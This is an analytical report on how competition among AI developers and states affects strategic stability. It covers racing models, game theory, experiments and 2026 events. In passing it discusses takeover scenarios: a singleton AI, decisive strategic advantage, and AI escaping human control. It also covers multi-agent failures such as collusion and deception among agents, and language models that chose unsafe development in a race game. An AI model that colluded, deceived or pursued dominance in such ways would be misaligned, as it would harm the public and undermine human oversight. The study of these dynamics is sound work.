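# How Rival Advanced AI Systems Affect Strategic Stability and Misuse by States

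## What strategic stability means when several advanced AI systems exist

Strategic stability means that no rival gains by striking first or by rushing to build more weapons. American strategists developed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union were building nuclear arsenals and each feared a surprise attack from the other. Researchers now apply it to advanced AI systems, meaning general-purpose AI at or near the best available that can carry out long tasks on its own. Several companies have such systems, and two states dominate the industry behind them. Whether that makes war, accidents and the abuse of power more likely depends partly on how many rivals there are, what kind each one is, and what each expects the others to do.

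### One dominant system or several

In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about what may follow once machines far exceed human intelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses at length whether there would be one such system or several. In a unipolar scenario, one AI system or its owner dominates. In a multipolar scenario, several coexist and none dominates. *Multipolar Scenarios*, a wiki entry on the AI risk discussion forum LessWrong, summarizes the multipolar case as one in which "no single AI or agent takes over the world".

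Bostrom called the dominant party a "singleton", a single decision-making body at the global level, which could be an AI, a dictatorship or a democratic world government. Much of the argument about which future to expect depended on how long AI takes to go from roughly human level to far beyond it, compared with how far the leading project is ahead of the next. If the transition takes days and the runner-up is months behind, the leader finishes alone and may hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it impose its will on all rivals. If it takes decades, followers have time to copy, hire and steal, and several projects finish at about the same time. Bostrom thought a multipolar world might not last, because the parties could unite by treaty or one of them could pull ahead later.

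Scholars of international politics use the same terms to count great powers, and the two uses are easy to confuse. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the AI world as bipolar, dominated by the United States and China, and adds that the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states hope for a multipolar one. Segal is counting states. Counting leading developers gives a different number, and counting running AI systems gives a far larger one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer can spread the one-time cost of training a model over millions of copies.

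### Developers, states and AI agents

A developer is an organisation, usually a company, that trains AI systems. Its rivals can take its customers, staff and investors, but they cannot lawfully attack its buildings, and courts can enforce contracts between developers in the same country. States have armed forces and no court above them that can make them comply, so a state that misjudges a rival can lose its independence. An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and takes actions toward a goal, rather than only answering questions. It acts for a person, company or state, called its principal, but its training may have left it with aims that the principal never wanted.

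These differences limit how far a result about one kind of rival applies to another. A state may strike first because it fears conquest, and no company has quite that fear. Two AI agents may be copies of one model or may be able to inspect each other's code, neither of which is true of governments. Hammond and colleagues think inspecting code could offer a new way to make promises credible, but they say that most results in this area are still theoretical.

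A country's AI developers and its government do not always act as one either. By Segal's figures, private US investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while federal spending on nondefence AI research was about $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025. The leading companies also understand their systems better than the officials who regulate them. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while US forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran. Segal argues that the Communist Party is clearly in command in China, even where the interests of firms and the state diverge. Treating the United States as a single AI rival is therefore less accurate than treating China as one.

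Making each AI agent do what its principal wants does not guarantee peace. Hammond and colleagues stress that two agents, each faithful to its own principal, can still come into conflict if the principals want incompatible things.

### Who has the strongest systems in December 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are close together at the top, and their order has changed within weeks. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58 points on its Intelligence Index, a composite of tests in coding, science, knowledge work and general reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57 points and Google's best entry had 50. *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (Souissi, 2026) reports that by the first week of November Google led with a newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon, at 60 points. Anthropic then retook the lead with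 Claude Fable 5.2. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. A day later, the firm's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) placed Google's Gemini 4 Neon third, with 61 points.

The ranking is different on Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two unnamed models. In the week of 16 to 22 November, Google held the top three places, Meta was fourth and Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Gemini 4 Carbon had 1527 points and Fable 5.2 had 1503, a small gap that, on the usual Elo formula, means voters would prefer the Google model about 53 times in 100. These votes measure taste more than ability, so the test-based indices are a better guide for questions of military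 or economic power.

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run or modify the models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models trail proprietary ones by counting the days since a proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka could compare only public models, and the companies may have reached these scores earlier in private.

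The lag also varies by skill. For cyber capabilities, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) puts the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind closed models. The gap may grow. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the lag for Chinese models at up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. Hardware supply also suggests a growing gap. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), 72% of the world's AI computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China.

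China's AI capability is spread across more companies, however. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, including the food-delivery firm Meituan, which trained its LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips. If one or two of these companies failed, China would still be near the front. By Bostrom's comparison of times, a three-month lag matters a great deal if the transition to far-superhuman AI takes weeks, but little if it takes years. Today's rankings cannot show how long that transition will take.

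### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

Strategic stability has two parts. Crisis stability means that neither side in a confrontation does better by striking first than by waiting. Arms-race stability means that neither side does better by rushing to build more weapons in calmer times.

Concern about crisis stability began with the worry that a surprise attack might destroy bombers on their runways. Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND Corporation analyst, argued in "The Delicate Balance of Terror" (1959) that because of this risk, owning nuclear weapons does not by itself deter an attack. Deterrence requires a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. The economist Thomas Schelling added in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that fear of attack can reinforce itself, since each side may strike only because it expects the other to strike for the same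 reason.

The design of weapons affects strategic stability as much as their number does. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying one missile in its silo. If every missile carries a single warhead, destroying 100 enemy missiles uses up 200 of the attacker's, which leaves the attacker weaker. If every missile carries ten warheads, the same attack takes only 20 missiles. In a crisis, a side with vulnerable ten-warhead missiles must therefore launch them or risk losing them.

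Arms-race stability depends on states being able to have enough weapons. A state whose submarines can survive any attack and then destroy the attacker's cities gains little from another hundred missiles. Missile defences weaken this stability because a rival that expects its missiles to be shot down will want more of them. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit such defences in 1972 for that reason. Arms-race stability can fail while crisis stability holds. For example, two states may compete to build well-hidden submarines at ruinous expense without either becoming more ready to attack.

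With AI, both conditions are harder to meet, or at least harder to check. A state might believe it has to act before a rival's AI project matures, which would be a failure of crisis stability. Arms-race stability usually depends on a point beyond which more weapons add little, and nobody has identified such a point for AI capability. A rival's progress is also harder to verify, because satellite images show missile silos but not how capable an unreleased model is. Cold War theory also dealt mostly with two sides. Three rivals form three pairs and five form ten, and what one state builds to feel safe from a second may alarm a third.

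### A security dilemma in numbers

That last problem is an instance of the security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz introduced in 1950. Steps one side takes to protect itself make the other side less safe, and both end up worse off. A simple game shows the logic. Two states, A and B, each choose once whether to hold back or attack, without knowing the other's choice. Higher numbers are better.

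| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A attacks** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If B attacks, A gets 2 by attacking and 1 by holding back. A therefore does better by attacking, whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both attack and each gets 2, when each could have had 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this pattern the Prisoner's Dilemma.

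The result depends on the payoff of 4 for attacking alone. A second-strike capability lowers that payoff, because an attacker who will suffer retaliation gains much less. Suppose that attacking alone is now worth only 2. Attacking then yields 2 whatever the other side does. If *p* is the probability that the other side attacks, holding back yields 3(1 − *p*) + 1*p*, or 3 − 2*p*, which is better than attacking as long as *p* is below one half. Peace is now possible, but it depends on what each side believes about the other. In line with Schelling's point about fear, a false alarm that pushes *p* above one half is enough to start a war that neither side wanted.

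Repetition can also sustain restraint, even with the original payoff of 4. Suppose the two sides play repeatedly, and each values a payoff in the next round at a fraction *d* of the same payoff now. Each side holds back until the other attacks, then attacks in every later round. A side that attacks first gains 1 immediately (4 instead of 3) but loses 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3). Those later losses are worth *d* + *d*² + *d*³ + … = *d*/(1 − *d*). Neither side benefits from attacking first if this sum is at least 1, which requires *d* to be at least one half.

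Restraint depends on three conditions. Each side must be able to see what the other did. There must be no known last round, because both sides would attack in it, and expecting that, they would attack in the round before, and so on back to the first. The victim must also survive to retaliate. If one successful attack removes the rival for good, the attacker collects 4 in every round, compared with 3 for keeping the peace, and no value of *d* makes restraint worthwhile. This last case is the worrying one for AI, because gaining a decisive strategic advantage would amount to such an attack.

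Even where the conditions hold, restraint is not guaranteed. In GovSim, a benchmark that Hammond and colleagues describe, 15 language models from 2024 shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution over many rounds. The best of them kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of cases, though newer models may do better. AI agents may also be able to cooperate in a way that states cannot. Two copies of one model will probably choose alike, so only the outcomes 3–3 and 2–2 in the table are realistic. Some decision theorists conclude that each copy should therefore hold back even in a single round. Others reject this inference because neither copy's choice causes the other's.

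### How interactions among AI agents go wrong

Writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond and colleagues give the fullest classification of such failures, dividing them into three types.

Miscoordination is failure to cooperate despite shared goals. One experiment used two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, one trained to yield to emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the United States, and the other by moving left, as in India. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Conflict is failure to cooperate because goals differ. This broad definition covers any outcome that the parties could have replaced with one that was better for at least one of them and worse for none. Mutual attack in the table qualifies, since both parties would do better with 3–3 than with 2–2. A one-sided attack does not, because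 every other outcome in the table leaves the attacker with less than 4, so the definition can miss cases where one party dominates another. Collusion is cooperation that harms others, as when pricing programs keep prices high at customers' expense.

More capable AI should help with miscoordination, because agents that want the same thing benefit greatly from better communication and better models of each other. The same authors don't expect this benefit for conflict and collusion, and think that greater capability could make the results worse.

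They also list seven risk factors, any of which can contribute to more than one type of failure:

- **Information asymmetries:** private information leads agents to misjudge or deceive one another.
- **Network effects:** a small change in the agents or in their connections alters the behaviour of the whole group.
- **Selection pressures:** training and competition favour agents with undesirable traits.
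- **Destabilising dynamics:** agents that adapt to one another set off feedback loops.
- **Commitment and trust:** agents cannot make credible promises, or use credible commitments to threaten.
- **Emergent agency:** a group of agents acquires goals or abilities that no member has.
- **Multi-agent security:** combinations of agents open new routes of attack.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced the classification in February 2025, said that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. Much of the list was therefore a forecast, based on small experiments and older cases such as the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Hammond and colleagues also left out any danger that would arise in much the same way from a single AI system. The classification therefore excludes a government's use of one model to watch its citizens. That is misuse, meaning harm that people deliberately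 use an AI system to cause.

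## Why rival developers and states race, and when they hold back

A developer that speeds up its AI work keeps most of the benefit, in customers and investment, but shares the added danger with everyone else. A state seeking military or economic advantage is in a similar position. This imbalance is the basic reason to expect a race. The rivals' speed and the chance that the race ends badly also depend on how close they are, what they know about each other and whether they can respond to each other's moves.

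### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The teams can stand for companies or states. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

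A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. The team does not care who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can match its score only by cutting its own safety to *s* − Δ. Winning that way gives the runner-up an expected payoff of *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking therefore pays when

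*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader sets its safety level at Δ/*e*, up to the maximum of 1. A level above Δ/*e* would tempt the runner-up to overtake, while a lower level than the leader's choice would add risk without helping it, since it already wins.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The runner-up could win by cutting its own safety to 0.2, for an expected payoff of 0.2, but it gets the same payoff by letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5). If the leader chose a safety of 0.6, the runner-up could win at 0.4, which is more than the 0.3 it would get by letting the leader win. With an enmity of 0.25, the leader's safety rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. Doubling the lead to 0.4 instead would have the same effect.

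In this model, if developers are exactly tied, no one has a lead, so safety is zero and disaster is certain. This extreme result comes from the extreme assumption that a single race decides everything. Today's leading developers are also nearly level, but so far each has been able to compete in the next round.

### Why knowing more can make the race more dangerous

Armstrong and his co-authors also worked out the average risk when teams know only their own capability, and when they do not know even that. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than risk-taking. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

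| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 2, enmity 1 | Five teams, µ = 2, enmity 1 | Two teams, µ = 0.5, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% |

With two teams and µ = 2, a team that knows nothing about either side's capability raises its chance of winning by 0.005 if it cuts its safety by 0.01. But it already had a one-in-two chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds 0.01 to its risk. The gain and the loss cancel, so the team stays fully safe. Once both capabilities are public, the teams can see when the race is close enough for a small cut to decide it. The capability gap is below 1 in three quarters of cases, and in all of those the leader gives up some safety.

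In the model, a race is always safest when teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. Which of the other two conditions is safer varies. When skill matters little and enmity is low, as in the last column, a race is safer if teams know everyone's capability than if they know only their own. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but not when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more entrants.

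Each team in this model chooses only once, so none can see what a rival does and respond. If they could, the value of information would change.

### When restraint can last

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, rises at a constant speed *g*, which is slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When it is above the threshold, both firms face a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that ends all their profits. The hazard stays level or rises as the more capable firm moves further above the threshold.

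A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. A firm can race by going at full speed, or pace by keeping level with the safety threshold, which carries no risk. Fudenberg and Koh measure the danger of racing by the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual hazard.

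Racing adds 1 − *g* more capability per unit of time than pacing. If both firms race, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). A firm that paces while its rival races gives up more profit growth, (1 − *g*)α, because the rival's progress reduces its profits either way. These two quantities divide the possible outcomes into three regions. The numbers are for α = 2 and β = 1.

| Effective hazard | Stable behaviour | If *g* = 0.5 | If *g* = 0.9 |
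|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Only racing | Below 0.5 | Below 0.1 |
| Between the two | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Only pacing | Above 1.0 | Above 0.2 |

"Stable" here means that neither firm would gain by changing its behaviour while the other's stays the same. In the bottom row, the danger is so great that a firm does better by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does.

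The middle row is the trap people usually have in mind when they talk about an AI race. With *g* = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and an effective hazard of 0.9, the future of each of two firms that start level is worth 0.40 times its current profit if both pace and 0.34 times if both race, so both would rather pace. Yet in Fudenberg and Koh's example, a firm with a small lead that slows down until its rival catches up, and then finds the rival still racing, gets 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The firms need a shared expectation that if one holds back, the other will too. One way to create it is for both to follow the rule from the repeated game described earlier, in which each firm paces for as long as the other does, then races forever.

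In this model, greater danger makes restraint easier, and moderate danger is the worse case. When *g* is 0.5, the "only racing" region includes hazards just under 0.5, or a 39% chance of disaster in each unit of time. The firms accept this risk because their profits are growing so fast. If they also discount the future heavily enough, no threat or promise can stop them, so a disaster eventually happens.

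Faster progress on safety shrinks the region in which racing is stable, but never eliminates it when hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold. The leader pauses and lets its rival catch up if safety starts only slightly behind, but keeps racing if safety starts far behind, because waiting would mean too much lost growth and continuing danger, so restraint is easier to begin early.

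### Hidden progress

Companies use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag *L* between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the capability. A firm that breaks an understanding that both will pace can race unseen for *L* units of time and build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival reacts.

Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is too low, and survives any lag if the hazard is high enough. In between, it survives only if the lag is short. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum lag of about 0.61 units of time, long enough for a cheat to gain a hidden lead of 0.30. They conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example by letting in outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous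 capabilities.

In the Armstrong model, information does harm because teams choose only once and can use it only to judge how much safety to sacrifice. Information helps when firms meet repeatedly, because they can also use it to catch and respond to cheating. Companies in 2026 are closer to this repeated competition, but a state that expects one breakthrough to decide everything may think that it will choose only once.

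### How the prize and the shared danger add up

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster three developers go because they compete, which neither of the previous models does. It covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each developer divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers, with the safety share fixed at 5%. A catastrophe caused by any one developer wipes out all three.

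Delay gives safety research longer to accumulate before each new level of capability, but it also keeps dangerous systems in use for more months. Gan calls the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay the "value of a month." Developers extend the delay until that value falls to the least they will accept, which Gan calls a "hurdle."

If the three developers acted as one, their hurdle would be the discount rate, 0.25% a month. A developer acting alone ignores the damage its speed could do to the other two, so it counts only a third of the hazard it adds, which triples the hurdle to 0.75%. A head start also improves its odds of winning a commercial prize worth half the industry's total value. In Gan's baseline, a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. Competition for the prize adds another 7.5 percentage points, which raises the hurdle to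 about 8.3% a month, 33 times what it would be if the developers acted jointly.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, prize unaffected by speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
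| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule nearly halts capability research. Progress continues only because Gan assumes that the stock of computing power doubles every six months. Even a rule that delays progress by at most a year lowers the chance of catastrophe by 28 percentage points.

The contest's share of the gap between 75% and 5.8% depends on whether one removes the contest before or after making developers count all of the hazard that their own research adds. Removing the contest first closes 63 of the 69 points, or 91% of the gap. If developers count the full hazard first, risk falls to 33%, and the contest accounts for only the remaining 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the two effects multiply. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard gives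 three times the relative weight to every private gain from speed, including the prize.

In Gan's model, one developer's restraint lowers risk much less than a common rule does. If one developer alone slows to the coordinated pace, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and risk falls to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the same restriction achieves when it binds everyone. Devoting more computing power to safety also lowers risk, but developers respond by racing harder. When a quarter of computing power goes to safety, racing developers put all the rest into capability research, and risk falls to 53.6%. A common rule with the same safety share lowers it to 4.1%. Safety audits that do not limit speed, such as those in the White House Accord of September 2026, therefore do not slow the race in the model.

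Open publication removes both forces. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from one shared frontier. No developer could get ahead, so none would gain an advantage by moving faster. Each developer's research would also advance everyone's frontier, and each would take into account all the danger it added. Gan shows that developers would then slow to the coordinated pace without any rule requiring it.

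This is compatible with the Armstrong model, in which a dead heat is the worst case, because the level teams in that model can still pull ahead by cutting safety, whereas Gan's cannot pull ahead at all. Actual releases fall well short of the ideal because they come late, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever the companies publish. Even an open-weight release does not reveal how the developer made the model.

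### Which of these results depend on the inputs

The 75% chance of catastrophe, the 18 months and the 50% research share are inputs to Gan's model. Gan took the first two from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would settle on the 50% share. The model is therefore useful for comparing arrangements, but it is not evidence that a real race would carry a 75% risk.

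Much of that comparison depends on the assumed danger. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The contest then explains 44% of the gap on average, less than the uncounted hazard does. Below a risk of about 12%, impatience and uncounted hazard would lead developers to put more than half their computing power into research even without the contest. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median risks of 5% to 10%. The surveys don't assume a fast transition, so their figures should be lower than the model's, but they are close enough to 12% to make the emphasis on prizes uncertain.

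The productivity of safety research matters even more. If time brought no safety knowledge, delay would only prolong exposure to danger, and developers would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. If safety research were a quarter less productive than in the baseline, racing developers would move at maximum speed and face an 89% risk. The case for slowing down therefore depends on whether safety research can make good use of the extra years.

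The length of the period matters less. A common rule still lowers the risk from 75% to 4% when the period is 36 months instead of 18. When the period is shorter than about 13 months, a 50% research share is not stable at any strength of contest, and at the baseline strength developers race at the maximum instead.

The finding that competitors go faster than they would if they chose a pace together is more robust. It holds whenever each competitor ignores part of the danger and going slightly faster increases the danger. Gan's common rule maximizes the developers' joint profits, so it leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. A rule that counted the public's losses would put more weight on safety, but it would also have to count what the public loses by waiting for better AI.

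### Why states may race harder, or less hard

A government that cares about the people it governs takes more of the danger of a catastrophe into account than a company concerned only with its future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that any concern for social losses makes pacing easier to sustain, and they think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China.

States may also care far more about winning. In the Armstrong model, a team that would otherwise certainly lose to a safe rival should accept any risk of disaster smaller than its enmity, so a team with an enmity of 0.3 should accept a risk of up to 30%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Even governments that try to act responsibly will probably disagree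 about what is safe, and if they do, the more optimistic one sets the pace.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is against a state's own interest because it raises the risk of catastrophe, makes the opponent more likely to race, and may bring smaller benefits than its advocates think. They reject the Prisoner's Dilemma, with racing in the place of attack, as a model of the contest between states, though advocates of racing often use it.

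Their last argument applies only if the opponent might still choose not to race. If China would race whatever the United States did, the case would depend only on the size of the risks and benefits. If China's decision depends on what it sees, the two states are in something like the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where either outcome can last. Unlike models of preemption, none of these models lets one rival attack another's project.

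### How people play the race

Two experiments have used a race game derived from a model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Two players act as companies. In each round, each player chooses safe development, which moves them one step, or unsafe development, which moves them one and a half. The unsafe choice also earns more points that round, 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe opponent and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. The game lasts at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, or the players split them if they are level.

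Each unsafe choice adds to a player's risk of losing everything, but the risk applies only if that player wins or ties. The experimenters set the maximum risk at 10%, 60% or 90%. A player who chose unsafe in every round faces the maximum, and one who chose it in half the rounds faces half the maximum.

Two players who always choose safe can each expect about 59 points. If both always choose unsafe, each can expect about 61 points when the maximum risk is 10%, 27 when it is 60% and 7 when it is 90%. The players therefore do slightly better if both race than if both are cautious at the lowest risk level, but much worse at the other two.

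For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the study. Before collecting data, they predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general appetite for risk would predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. People made unsafe choices about equally often at both risk levels. Only a third group, added later with a maximum risk of 10%, behaved measurably differently.

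They then looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players had about 2.3 times the odds of choosing unsafe after their opponent had done so. The effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a quarter lower for each step further ahead a player was. That result is barely significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when each player's first move is excluded (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen unsafe themselves, the pattern disappears or slightly reverses.

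The experiment provides stronger evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking than that they take risks because they have fallen behind. Copying alone is enough to keep a race going, and it fits the region where racing and pacing can both last. But the players were members of the public with small sums at stake, and each player's risks affected only that player. Developers impose part of their risk on others, so they have less reason to be cautious than the players did.

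### How language models play it

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on the same game, making AI systems the rivals. It compared 60 sequences of play from each model with 340 from the human experiment. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54%.

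The models' play was also more uniform than people's. The researchers grouped similar sequences of choices into eleven patterns, and people used all of them. Three patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's play, and two covered all of Claude Opus 5's. Opus chose unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk level and almost never at the highest. It probably played mostly safe at the middle level too, since it chose unsafe 33% of the time on average. If two identical players must either always play safe or always play unsafe, the option Opus favored is the better one at each level, though this does not show that the model worked it out.

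Among the models that Pham and colleagues tested this way, instructions that described the company's executive as a risk-taker instead of as highly cautious raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Human players' own appetite for risk had almost no relation to how they played. If companies or governments have AI agents make such decisions, the instructions they give the agents may matter more than any fixed disposition of the model.

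Adding rivals had no consistent effect. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. This differs from the jump to maximum speed in Gan's model, but the results are only loosely comparable because adding players also changed the game's payoffs.

It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the game, because Pham and colleagues tested understanding in detail only on an eighth, the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time. The seven may have understood the game better. None of them is among the leading systems of December 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how those systems would behave.

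### What developers did in 2026

Anthropic's safety policy once contained the kind of one-sided restraint that these models predict will not last. The company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its AI models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) released a third version of the policy, which it describes as a voluntary framework. This version dropped the pledge to pause, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One executive said this was partly because it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

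Gan's numbers partly support the executive. By Gan's formula, if one developer alone slowed to the coordinated pace, its chance of winning the prize would fall from one in three to about one in a hundred, but the risk of catastrophe would still fall by 18 percentage points. The old pledge was also conditional and might never have required such a drastic slowdown.

The prize was very large. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public share offering on 19 November raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The day before, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) had announced a public statement accusing the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. More than 1,000 people had signed it by 24 November, including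 Nobel and Turing prize winners. The signatories evidently disagreed about how fast AI should advance, since *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they also included Beff Jezos, a leading voice of a movement that wants AI development to go faster.

Anthropic may prefer a slower race but be unable to slow it alone, or it may mainly want to win. A company with either motive would drop a pledge that bound only itself. Either could also support a rule that binds every developer, because in Gan's model such a rule raises the developers' joint profits. A sacrifice that no rival matched would be better evidence of Anthropic's motive.

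Some developers did stop for a time. OpenAI paused some of its work and shelved a planned release during 2026. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Pure racing models do not predict such pauses, probably because they treat danger as shared. But a visible failure of a company's own system also drives away its customers and invites lawsuits and regulation, which gives the company a private motive for caution like the one in the experimental game.

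A company can pause releases while it keeps improving its models internally. This reduces the immediate danger to the public from their use, but rivals can see less of the company's progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the longer delay before rivals see that progress makes restraint harder to sustain, unless the company lets outsiders check what it is building.

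## Whether a lead in AI can become dominance over other states

A government has the most reason to race if the first state with sufficiently advanced AI could dominate all the others. The argument that it could starts with AI taking over much of the work of AI research, which makes AI improve faster. The improved systems design and run factories and robots, which build more factories and robots, and the same research and industry produce better weapons. Eventually the leader improves so fast that no rival can catch up, and it then holds what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage.

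### How growth changes what a lead is worth

How much advantage a short lead gives depends on how much capability grows during it. If capability doubles every *D* months, a leader who is *T* months ahead is 2 to the power *T*/*D* times as capable as the follower. The last column below uses a lead of 93 days, which is how far the best Chinese open-weight model trailed in early December 2026.

| Capability doubles every | Six-month lead | 93-day lead |
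|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 4 times | 2 times |
| 1 month | 64 times | 8 times |

Capability here has to be a measurable quantity, such as the amount of research a fixed number of chips can do in a day. Nobody knows how much military power a state would gain from 64 times as much research.

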